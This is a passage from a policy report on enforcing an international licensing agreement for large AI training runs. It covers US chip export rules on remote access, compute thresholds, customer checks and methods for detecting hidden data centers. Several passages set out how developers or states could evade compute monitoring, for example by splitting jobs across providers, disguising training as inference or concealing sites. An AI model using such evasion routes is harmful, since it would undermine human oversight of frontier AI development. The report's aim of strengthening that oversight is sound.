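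BIS did not declare that renting is an export. It wrote an end-use control on the chips themselves. A company needs a license to export them, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country if it knows that they will go into a data center that gives certain customers a significant amount of computing power. These customers are companies with headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China, and companies whose ultimate parent is based there. The data center itself can be in any foreign country. (Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, puts the affected data centers in the embargoed countries, which is a misreading.)

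A company is judged by what it knows at the time of the transaction. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it if a company deliberately avoids finding out. A server maker that sells 5,000 chips to a new data center in Chile cannot ignore that the only announced tenant is a Chinese internet company. If the tenant is a Chilean bank and nobody has reason to expect another, the maker does not need a license.

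The rule also covers an operator who fills the building with uncontroversial tenants and brings in a Chinese one later. A data center that starts to supply significant computing power to a restricted customer after the chips have arrived needs a license, just as it would for a new transfer. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to an operator who had no part in the original sale. This is probably the rule's most useful provision for a licensing agreement, because chips last for years and no seller can know what every future customer will train.

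The restrictions also cover indirect access, so a broker cannot rent the chips and sublet them to a Chinese lab. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid them either. US rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but that exemption does not apply if anyone in the supply chain knows of the prohibited use. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects data centers and exporters to check who owns or controls their customers.

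"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. Morrison Foerster explains that the total can come from one data center or from several linked ones, meaning sites that an operator has connected to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Suppose an operator has three linked sites, each with 300 H100s for Chinese customers. Each site has less than 5 million TPP, but together they have 14.3 million, so the operator needs a license.

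Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license to continue. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) says the whole rule takes effect after 90 days, but new transactions needed a license from 19 November. An operator that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions", so it could lose access to new chips but not necessarily to those it already has. In 90 days, a customer with 29,000 H100s could finish nine-tenths of a 10^26 FLOP training run. A licensing agreement that copied this grace period would need to forbid new runs during it.

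Finally, the rule exempts recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees next. The rest of the rule mostly requires an operator to know who its customer is, but an operator that relies on this exemption also has to know what the customer is computing, because the same chips can train a language model.

### What fits under the threshold

The threshold sounds large but is equivalent to a fairly small cluster:

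- Size: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 TPP per chip = about 758 H100-equivalents
- Speed at 40% use: 758 × 0.4 × 990 × 10^12 = 3.0 × 10^17 operations a second
- Time to reach 10^24 FLOP: 10^24 ÷ (3.0 × 10^17) = 3.3 × 10^6 seconds, or about 39 days

Such a cluster draws about 1.1 MW and would have cost around $24 million at 2025 prices. The MIRI drafts require any cluster larger than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility, and this one is about 47 times that size. A Chinese company can rent this much computing power without anyone needing a license under section 744.24, and reach the drafts' ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in under six weeks. Under the drafts' assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and 50% use, it would take about 15 days.

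The threshold is fairly strict for BIS's purpose, which was to hold back companies that want to train leading models. A cluster at the threshold would need more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The Chinese engineers in Kuala Lumpur rented perhaps 2,400 chips, about three times the threshold, so the company that rented them the chips would now need a license.

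A licensing agreement would have to choose its own number. The table gives the TPP of the clusters calculated earlier, which reach each limit in 100 days.

| Limit on a training run | H100s needed | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 4.6 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 46 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 460 million |

With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the American threshold leaves a margin of nearly a factor of four. Better algorithms would quickly erase that margin. If the computation needed to train a given model falls threefold a year, then in about 15 months, 758 H100s could spend 100 days training a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today. At the sixfold rate, they could do so in nine months' time.

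A threshold for chips also doesn't account for time, so a developer can stay under it by training on fewer chips for longer. An agreement would therefore need a second threshold for total computation, which Egan and Heim preferred in 2023. Cloud providers already bill by the chip-hour, and chip-hours can be converted into FLOP. For example, 1,000 H100s running for 30 days amount to 720,000 chip-hours, or about 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilization.

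### The headquarters test

The headquarters test for customers is older than the rule on renting. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to a company that is based in China or has a Chinese ultimate parent, even if the chips go to its subsidiary in another country. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to a different section of the regulations in January 2025. When BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too.

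According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary could not buy the chips without a license. It could still rent them from a Singaporean company until the November rule closed that option above the threshold.

The guidance allowed "bona fide operators" of data centers to continue using and servicing their existing chips until further notice. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains that this covers operators who may have received chips without a valid license. But Holland & Knight (2026) points out that BIS did not define "bona fide operators".

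Headquarters are easy to check, and the test prevents the simplest evasion, renting through a foreign subsidiary. It works less well against companies that move their parent company abroad, as Manus did, or register there from the start. The test also does not affect the British developer in the earlier example, an American developer, or a host state that trains its own models, so under the current rule all of them could rent or use any number of chips in a non-member state.

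### Adapting the rule to unapproved runs

A licensing agreement could keep the structure of section 744.24 and replace the customer's headquarters with the status of the run. The core of the clause might be:

*A license is required to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the exporter, owner or operator knows that they will supply more than a set amount of computing power to a training run that the licensing authority has not approved.*

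This would cover developers of every nationality. It would also cover a host government's own program, since a run on the government's cluster would make its chips subject to the same license requirement. Most of the other provisions would need some adjustment:

| Provision | US rule | Version for a licensing agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Headquarters of the customer or its ultimate parent | No approval for the run |
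| Threshold | 12,000,000 TPP | A TPP limit that falls over time, plus a limit on total FLOP |
| Time of the check | Sale of the chips and any later change of use | The same, and the start of each large job |
| Existing customers | 90 days to get a license | No new large runs until approval |
| Exempt uses | Recommender systems | Only uses that the operator can verify |
| Decision | Case by case | Refusal without run approval, automatic license with it |

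In the United States, BIS could probably add the clause without a new statute once a treaty was in force, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already lists the country's declared international obligations among the reasons for restricting exports. But the clause would have no effect until an authority existed that could approve training runs. Congress would also have to cover data centers at home, because section 744.24 applies to exports and transfers abroad. The House of Representatives has passed a Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. If it became law, officials could regulate chip rentals directly instead of treating them as transfers of chips.

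Other members would have more to do, because few countries claim control over goods after they have left, as the United States does with re-exports. Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands could pass similar laws, or require their exporters to put the condition into every sales contract. Until then the clause would depend mostly on American enforcement, and a US president who lost interest in the agreement could stop applying it.

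An existing American program could supply part of the licensing. Since October 2024, foreign data centers that meet physical security and cybersecurity standards have been able to apply for advance approval, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* describes. Exporters can then ship chips to approved centers under one general authorization instead of a separate license for each delivery. Members could add run approvals to the conditions for that status, which would give operators a commercial reason to seek the run approvals.

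### Checking the run as well as the customer

Operators can check a customer's headquarters in public documents, and it rarely changes. They would need a different kind of check to tell whether a training run was approved, because a customer could start an unapproved run at any time. The licensing authority could give each approved run a number, which the customer would supply before the job began. The operator would confirm with the authority that the number was genuine and matched the customer, the site and the amount of computation. The operator would then count the chip-hours used and stop the job if they exceeded the approved amount.

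A customer without a number might rent a large cluster and claim that it only wanted to run a finished model. The operator could check this claim by monitoring the chips' activity, without reading the customer's data. A large training run usually keeps a whole cluster busy for weeks, with constant traffic between the chips, while the load from running a finished model rises and falls with user demand. Monitoring would catch careless customers, but perhaps not one willing to waste some capacity to disguise a training run.

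A developer could also split a job between providers. It could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies, none of which would see anything above the American threshold. If it could make the clusters work together, it would have 7,000 chips. The MIRI drafts count chips together if they work on the same job. An agreement should copy that rule, but no single provider could apply it. Egan and Heim saw that providers would have to share information and asked for guidance on how to do so without breaking antitrust law. It may be simpler for each provider to report its large customers to the authority, which would add up the totals.

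These controls work poorly if the developer owns the data center. HUMAIN, for example, plans to run its own sites and build its own models, so it would be checking itself. For such sites, the authority would need tamper-resistant logs, outside auditors and a right to inspect, all agreed before the chips arrived. The American rule has a milder version of the same weakness because it relies on data center operators to investigate customers who may be paying them tens of millions of dollars.

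### The 2023 plan for customer checks

Egan and Heim took the idea of customer checks from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to verify their clients' identities. At the time, American cloud companies had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. Under the proposal, the government would set a computing threshold and revise it regularly. Providers would identify customers above it, look for fraud, keep records and report customers who matched the government's high-risk profiles. Officials could then block particular customers.

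The proposal was an alternative to a bill in Congress that would have banned Chinese access to controlled chips through the cloud. Egan and Heim thought a complete ban would be hard to enforce and would push Chinese companies toward their own chips or other suppliers. In their view, customers who stayed with American providers would at least remain visible, and small amounts of computing power were not a strategic concern.

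The government took up part of the plan. Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to write such rules for foreign customers, and the department published a draft in January 2024. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order a year later. Since then customer checks have returned in narrower forms, as conditions for getting chips. The January 2026 policy, for example, requires Chinese buyers to screen remote users. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that this screening is meant particularly to keep out parties on American blacklists or with ties to foreign militaries. The November rule added a threshold for the chips' capacity, whereas Egan and Heim wanted one for total computation. The checks are also still meant to keep chips from particular customers. The 2023 paper's broader purpose,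 to give the government early warning of risky AI development by anyone, has mostly disappeared.

### How far American operators reach

Governments can also regulate their own companies abroad. If an American firm runs a data center in a non-member state, the US government could order the firm to require run approvals, regardless of export rules. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many data centers this might cover.

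In the second and third quarters of 2024, the researchers searched for data center projects in 193 countries. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each country, used Google and industry databases where that gave no clear answer, and reviewed all the data by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, with $360 billion of reported investment. For each project, they looked for the operator, meaning a company that ran the site or provided cloud services there. Few projects disclosed how many chips they had, so the researchers used investment as a rough measure of computing capacity.

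| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US companies | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese companies | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Other domestic companies | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects, but those projects made up about half of the total value. By another estimate, 54% of the world's computing capacity is inside the United States. Richardson and colleagues added 48% of the 46% located elsewhere and concluded that American law might reach about 76% of world capacity, or 80% for AI data centers.

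These figures are rough. The calculation treats every project with an unknown operator as out of reach. Among projects with a known operator, American companies account for about 75% of the investment, and if the same were true of the rest, the total would be nearly 90%. On the other hand, China discloses little about its data centers, so the sample probably contains too few of them. The search also ended before the UAE and Saudi Arabia announced their largest projects.

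The 80% figure can make control over American operators abroad seem to add more than it does. In the 2025 data that Gomes cites, the United States has three-quarters of AI cluster performance and China has 15%. If American firms run 56% of the remaining tenth, the total under American jurisdiction is again about 80%, but data centers abroad contribute only about 6 percentage points of it. American jurisdiction covers so much computing power mainly because most of it is in the United States. A developer who wants to avoid approval needs only one large site abroad run by a non-American firm.

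Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of projects without an identifiable American or Chinese operator in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa. These countries may not escape export controls, however, because every AI project whose chips the researchers could identify used American-designed ones. The United States could in principle restrict future deliveries, but most buyers in these four countries currently need no license. An agreement would hardly work without Taiwan and South Korea, which are among the five main chip suppliers, so India and South Africa are the more important gaps. China is a different case because it has its own operators and chips.

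China could cover a few places that the United States cannot. Chinese companies were the only identified operators in eight countries, mostly in Africa and South Asia, though their projects there involved almost no AI investment. If China joined an agreement, it could require those companies to seek approvals too.

A legal claim on an operator is also weaker than physical control of the building. American and Chinese laws both require companies to hand over data they store abroad, and host states have objected to such demands. A host could forbid the operator to obey a foreign order, or replace it with a local company. The operator could refuse to continue, and the host might find a 29,000-chip cluster difficult to operate alone, but it would need to do so for only about three months to complete a training run.

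### Objections from industry and host governments

The most immediate complaint is the cost of compliance. Wang (2026), in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*, expected a rule on remote access to mean more compliance work for cloud and data center companies in Southeast Asia. Operators now have to trace who ultimately uses their chips and who owns those customers, perhaps through several holding companies. They don't have to do this for most customers, since few rent enough to reach the threshold, the equivalent of 758 H100s. A licensing agreement might make part of the work easier, because verifying an approval number takes less time than verifying a chain of ownership.

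The American chip companies' trade association, SIA (2025), objected in its comments on the AI Diffusion Rule that the rule covered mainstream products regardless of use or cluster size. Section 744.24 mostly meets that objection, because whether it applies depends on both. The license requirements that the same rule created for five named countries do not meet it, because they apply to small purchases as well as large ones.

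Strict rules could also send customers to foreign competitors. There were few of these in 2024, as the tiny Chinese share of AI investment in the 775 projects suggests. That could change if Chinese cloud companies get more chips and China stays outside the agreement. A developer refused by every American-supplied data center might then rent a Chinese one, where members would know even less about the training run.

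Operators also want to know whether their past business was legal. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS made several contestable statements in the November rule about the legality of data centers that had already served Chinese customers. Companies that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have reason to feel unfairly treated. An agreement could avoid this dispute by stating that earlier rentals were lawful and requiring approval only from a fixed date. But developers might rush to start training runs before that date, so members would need to keep the lead time short.

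Host governments can reasonably ask why the United States singled them out. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS published no country-by-country evidence for its choice, and that being a busy trading or electronics hub does not show that a country tolerates smuggling. A rule about unapproved training runs would not need a list of suspect countries, since it would apply equally to data centers in Norway and Malaysia.

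The objection about sovereignty is harder to answer. India and the European Commission both promote local data centers partly to reduce dependence on other countries. A government that has paid for a data center on its own soil may not accept Washington deciding who rents it. Richardson and colleagues think the United States would probably have to negotiate such control with host states, and that some may accept it in return for better facilities. But the clause would impose the agreement's main requirement on states that have declined to join. Members can reply that the condition comes with the chips and that nobody has to buy them, but this reply is weak while there are so few other chips to buy. Hosts would probably accept decisions more readily from an international authority on which they had a seat than from the US Commerce Department.

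## Finding large clusters in states that admit no inspectors

Export rules and run approvals do nothing about a cluster that members do not know exists. A state outside the agreement can refuse entry to inspectors, and members would then have to find its clusters from outside. They could probably find a site that draws 42 megawatts (MW), the power a 10^26 FLOP training run needs today, unless the host worked hard to hide it. A 4 MW site, enough for a 10^25 FLOP run, would be much harder to find. At any size, it is very hard to tell from outside what the chips are doing.

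### Whose consent each method needs

National technical means is the arms-control term for watching a state without its consent, usually with satellites and signals intelligence. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more broadly, applying it to five of its ten methods for detecting unauthorized data centers and training runs. Three of the others need access to a site, and two need rules about how companies make chips.

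Methods for finding large clusters can be sorted by whether the suspected state has to cooperate. For a compute haven, it also helps to ask which state has to agree, because it is often a state other than the haven.

| Method | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Nobody for satellites; the host for aircraft in its airspace |
| Energy monitoring | Nobody for images of power lines; the grid operator for meter readings |
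| Whistleblowers | Only the whistleblower |
| Customs data | The states that ship the goods |
| Financial intelligence | The states whose banks handle the payments |
| Data center inspections | The host |
| Chip factory inspections | The state where the factory stands |
| AI developer inspections | The state where the developer has its offices |
| Chip location tracking | The chipmaker and its government, and an owner who keeps the chip online |
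| Reporting by the chip itself | The same |

Data center inspections are the only checks that depend entirely on the haven's cooperation. If the chip-making states were members, inspectors could count chips as they left the factory. If a developer trained abroad but kept its offices in a member state, its home government could question the staff and read the training records there.

### Satellite and thermal images

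AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a large data center needs bulky cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators, and a substation. The researchers count the cooling units and fans, measure the fans, and convert the result into megawatts using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. They think 80% of their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

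Analysts looking for data centers usually start from a hint. In one case, they read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, and searched images of the area for freshly cleared land. They found some likely buildings and confirmed them by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana. Searching a whole country without such a hint would be far more work.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site can get before each detection method fails, and puts the limit for satellites at about 10 MW. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. A data center with 10,000 H100s can fit into 2,000 square meters, so an array of cooling towers would look unusual beside a building that size. A 1 MW site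 can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit into a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

The 10 MW limit is based on one small test, in which image-classifying software found every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. But a host can weaken all of these methods by concealing a site, and in that case Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

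Better algorithms would soon push important sites below the limit. A job that takes 42 MW today would take less than 10 MW in about 16 months if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, and in less than ten months if it grew sixfold each year.

Infrared images can show that a building is giving off heat even when its cooling equipment is hard to see, and Wasil and colleagues consider them particularly promising. Foundries and Bitcoin mines also give off heat, however, so these images are better evidence that a suspected data center is running than that a building is a data center.

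Analysts can also misread a building they have already found. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Even good software would mostly produce false alarms, because real targets are rare. Suppose a country has 5,000 large industrial buildings, and one of them is an unlicensed AI data center. If the software always flags the data center but also flags 1% of the other buildings, analysts get a list of about 51, each with a 2% chance of being the data center. If electricity records look suspicious for the data center and for only a tenth of the others on the list, about six buildings remain and the chance rises to 17%. Checking import records,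 with the same error rates, would raise it to about 67%. These error rates are invented, and the gain is smaller if one harmless cause, such as a Bitcoin mine, triggers all three checks.

### What public researchers have found

Epoch AI's database of data centers shows how much outsiders can learn without spies. It began in late 2025 with 13 large American sites that had about 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with 44% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December the estimated share was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

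Epoch AI's database now has almost 100 sites. One edition listed 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts, which counts only the power for computing equipment. Epoch AI ranks DayOne Nusajaya in Johor, Malaysia, fifth in the world at 473 MW, about eleven times the power of a 42 MW cluster. Several of the biggest sites in possible host states will therefore probably be public knowledge before any agreement starts.

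However, 46% coverage does not mean researchers would find 46% of hidden sites, because many owners of the known sites had announced their projects, applied for permits or talked to reporters. Most of these sites are also in the United States, where many local governments put permits online. Epoch AI warns that unlisted sites below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing power.

Total data center capacity is hard to estimate in a large country that discloses little, such as China. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, mapped more than 1,000 data centers there, with over 24 gigawatts of capacity. They note that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15.

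Researchers can learn much more about a single site. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied a campus in Inner Mongolia with three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. One zone had few cooling towers, so they concluded it probably did not hold powerful AI chips. In the other two they found four buildings with dense cooling, enough for 286 MW of IT power. They could tell that some of the buildings were running because they saw water vapor above a tower and the colored blurs that appear on fans when they move.

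Because the images could not show how full the buildings were, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) multiplied the capacity by the reported share of server racks in use in the area, about 76%. It then used Huawei's sales to work out the likely chips, and estimated that the three operating buildings held the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

At 40% efficiency, a cluster at the low end would need 81 days for a 10^26 FLOP run, and one at the high end would need 21. Even the low estimate is above the 29,000 chips needed to finish such a run in 100 days, so the uncertainty matters little for a licensing agreement. A site with a central estimate of 30,000 chips would be much harder to judge, because a similar range of uncertainty would extend below 29,000.

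Horinger also shows how much warning a new site gives. Land clearing began in October 2023, and the first building, with 42 MW of IT power, was running by June 2025. Members watching from the start would have had 20 months to investigate before any training began. An existing building refitted for AI would give them much less time.

### Power and grid data

The table compares a 42 MW cluster with other loads. The Bitcoin figure comes from Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite 137 American mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The figures for the smelter and the desalination plant are calculated from typical energy needs of 14 megawatt-hours per tonne of aluminum and 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic meter of fresh water.

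| Site | Power |
|---|---|
| AI cluster for a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days | 42 MW |
| Desalination plant, 300,000 cubic meters a day | 44 MW |
| Average of the American Bitcoin mines | 75 MW |
| Aluminum smelter, 100,000 tonnes a year | 160 MW |

A 42 MW load is clearly industrial, but its size doesn't indicate AI. All four sites also run day and night, so their demand is fairly flat, unlike an office block's. In the Gulf, which has desalination plants and smelters, an analyst who looked only for large, steady loads would get many false alarms.

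Other features help distinguish a data center from other large facilities. A smelter takes in alumina and ships out metal, and a desalination plant needs pipes to the sea. A data center has hardly any freight once the servers are in place. A Bitcoin mine is the closest match, but its owner has less reason to buy rows of backup generators, because a power cut costs the owner only lost earnings.

Power lines are easier to find than meter readings. Scher and colleagues point out that public satellite images show the transmission lines to smelters and desalination plants, and they doubt that any large data center currently relies on buried ones. They also suggest inspecting every aluminum smelter to check that nobody has converted it into a data center, but that would work only in states that admit inspectors. Elsewhere, members would need intelligence or help from a neighbor that sells the host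 electricity. Scher and colleagues expect governments to share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive.

A site's energy use also limits how much training it can have done. At the efficiency assumed for the 42 MW cluster, H100s do about 10^21 FLOP per megawatt-hour, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 100,000 megawatt-hours. A site that has used 20,000 megawatt-hours in total cannot have completed such a run on H100s. Newer chips do more work with the same energy, so investigators should assume the most efficient chips the host could have.

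### Training or serving?

Suppose members have established that a building holds 29,000 H100s. The owner says the chips run a finished model for paying customers, and nothing about the building contradicts this, because training can use the same chips, racks and cooling. Huawei's documents describe the main servers at Horinger as suitable for both training and inference. Even at American sites, Epoch AI sometimes does not know which AI company is using the chips, or what share of them it uses.

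A steady power load would be only weak evidence of training, and investigators would need frequent meter readings to detect it, because a satellite image shows only one moment. Evidence about the business may be more useful. A company that serves a model at this scale should have customers, prices and a lot of network traffic, although it could still reserve part of the cluster for training.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states cannot reliably get detailed knowledge of each other's computations without cooperation. Outside monitoring can show a program's broad features, such as its investment in chips and power. Members of the agreement can therefore often prove that a haven could carry out an unlicensed training run long before they can prove that it is doing so.

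### Counting chips from factory to buyer

Members can also look for gaps in the chip count, which does not require anyone to recognize a building:

Missing chips = chips delivered − chips at known sites − chips re-exported or scrapped

Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Of the rest, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million. If each matched an H100, that would be enough for 34 clusters of 29,000 chips. That is a rough upper limit on how many chips could be hidden, and it doesn't show that anyone has hidden that many.

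The method works best for small countries. A 1% error in a world total of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000, enough for seven large clusters. A 1% error for a country that has imported 60,000 chips is 600, so an analyst could notice a missing cluster of 2,900. Members should therefore keep a separate account for each possible host.

A gap in the chip records may have an ordinary explanation. Cottier and Bye assume four months between the sale of a Huawei chip and its first use, when it may be in a warehouse or on a ship. A server that goes back to the factory for repair can appear twice in the records. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal which building it is in.

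### Trade and financial records

Members can search their own companies' records without asking the host state. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for imports of AI hardware that far exceed the needs of a country's known data centers. They compare this with Blue Lantern, a US program in which officials check the buyers of American weapons before granting a license, before shipment and after delivery. The check after delivery would need the host's permission, but an exporting state can make the first two a condition of sale.

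Purchases other than chips can also reveal a project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that data centers need many other specialized components, and recommends using suppliers' records to find hidden data centers. An order for cooling towers, transformers and dozens of backup generators, all for one address, would be a useful lead even if the chips came from elsewhere.

Customs codes generally do not separate AI servers from other computers, so an ordinary upgrade by a bank or phone company can look suspicious. Trading hubs such as Singapore also import far more electronics than they use. Payments are harder to overlook, since 29,000 H100s cost roughly $900 million. Banks in member states could report unusual hardware purchases, as American banks already report suspected money laundering. The reports would show who paid, but often not where the machines went, and would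 not cover payments between banks in non-member states.

### Insiders and intelligence agencies

People who work at a site can report what satellites cannot show, including what the chips are training. Wasil and colleagues recommend giving them secure channels, legal protection and rewards. Their model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. After three people revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money, the commission paid them $83 million out of a $415 million settlement.

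Whistleblower rewards tied to fines would not work well for a haven, because members of the agreement may be unable to fine anyone there. A fund that pays fixed rewards would be better, along with a right for whistleblowers and their families to settle in a member state. Small sites are also harder to find this way, because they employ fewer people who could report them.

Informants can be mistaken, hold a grudge or want the money, and intelligence agencies can misjudge them. Agencies may also intercept messages that describe a training run in detail but be unable to show them to other members without revealing how they got them. Such material is most useful for deciding where to look for evidence that agencies can share.

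### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

A location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and returns the answer, while the server measures the delay. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways:

Maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

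Take a server in Singapore and a chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. A perfectly straight cable would give a round trip of 3 milliseconds. Real cables bend and network equipment adds delay, so the answer might take 6 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 600 km of Singapore. It cannot be in Beijing, 4,500 km away, because a fiber signal would need at least 45 milliseconds. (A stricter calculation uses the speed of light in a vacuum and gives a limit of 900 km.)

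Several servers in different directions can narrow down a chip's location, but rarely to a single building. They could not easily distinguish Singapore from Johor, since 25 km adds only a quarter of a millisecond. Extra delay can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never closer, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is near the server. A slow reply may only mean that the network is busy, and treating it as proof of smuggling would cause false alarms.

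The check works only if the key stays secret, because a computer near the server can use a copied key to answer for a chip on another continent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this the main security issue and expects chips to need better protection against tampering.

In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose this requirement (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The department could choose signal checks or settle for periodic audits. Rehman argues that inspectors should arrive at random or at very short notice, because owners could prepare for periodic audits.

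The trade association for American chip companies called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, one of its members, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. Foster, who cosponsors the bill, said the company never put this in writing. In November 2026 Congress was still deciding whether to include the bill in its annual defense act.

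Even if the law passes, it would help little with chips that companies have already sold. The text Rehman quotes covers chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it does not seem to cover a chip that stays in the data center where it already is. Engineers could add a second processor to older chips to do the checking, but they would need permission to enter the data center.

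Location checks are also better at catching smugglers than at finding havens. If a Saudi data center bought its chips legally, a check would confirm that the chips are in Saudi Arabia but not show what they are training. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that a check would not catch a developer who rents chips abroad either.

### Whether to track chips or search for buildings

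*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues for concentrating on chips rather than data centers. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws only about 6 MW, and several such clusters might share one training run. A search for data centers would also turn up mostly irrelevant ones, because more than 80% of the industry's electricity went to other kinds of computing when the paper appeared. Some of those sites would hold government secrets. By contrast, fewer than 20 factories make the chips.

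This is convincing for chips that leave the factory after tracking begins. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise find that tracking new chips can work at any threshold, while the search for hidden sites fails first as the threshold falls. They expect the search to be necessary only when an agreement starts, because members would declare most of their existing chips and all new chips would go to monitored sites.

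A non-member declares nothing, so its existing chips stay uncounted for as long as they work. An agreement without China would also leave new Chinese chips uncounted. Huawei had sold about 1.5 million units of its two main AI chips by the end of March 2026, according to the estimates that Cottier and Bye use.

Members should therefore put most of their long-term effort into tracking chips, but they should first inventory what each possible host already has. The inventory would be easiest to make before the agreement takes effect, when exporters' records would still be recent, owners would have less reason to hide anything, and more of the important sites would be above 10 MW.

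### From a suspicion to a finding

Other members have good reason to be careful with secret evidence. In 2003 the United States presented satellite images and informants' claims about Iraqi weapons to the UN Security Council, and much of the case turned out to be wrong. A government that has to act against a trading partner will want to check the evidence itself.

Members may need to prove that a cluster is above the size limit, that it has carried out an unapproved run, and that a particular company or government is responsible. Images and chip counts can often establish the size, but evidence of the run and of who ordered it will usually have to come from insiders, documents or the finished model. Members should agree in advance how much proof each response requires. A refusal to sell more chips might require only proof of the cluster's size, while a penalty against a developer would require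 proof of all three.

An investigation could go like this:

1. Write down the lead and every ordinary explanation for it, such as a Bitcoin mine or a commercial cloud. Investigators should try to rule these out before they look for more signs of AI.

2. Estimate the site's size as a range and compare the low end with the limit. If the low end is below the limit, the site stays on a watch list.

3. Find independent evidence of a different type. An image and a supplier's invoice count as two pieces of evidence, but two news reports that quote the same official count as one.

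4. Ask the host and the operator for an explanation, meter readings or a single visit, and set a deadline of perhaps two weeks. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can call inspections of its members at short notice, and a host might accept one such visit without joining the agreement. A refusal justifies more scrutiny but proves nothing, because the site may hold military or commercial secrets.

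5. Investigate what the chips are doing. Relevant evidence includes energy use, customers, the researchers who work there and any new model that no approved run explains.

6. Give the evidence to a technical panel from several members, including one on good terms with the host. The panel should redo the estimates from the original images. It should also assess some known sites without being told which they are, so that members learn how often it is wrong.

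7. Publish a separate confidence level for the size, the run and the responsible party, along with any dissent. If part of the evidence has to stay secret, the finding should hold up without it.

A 100-day training run could easily end before the panel reports. Investigators should therefore begin when builders clear the land or a large order of chips leaves the factory, and have the size estimate ready before the site starts operating.

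## Offering host states terms for joining

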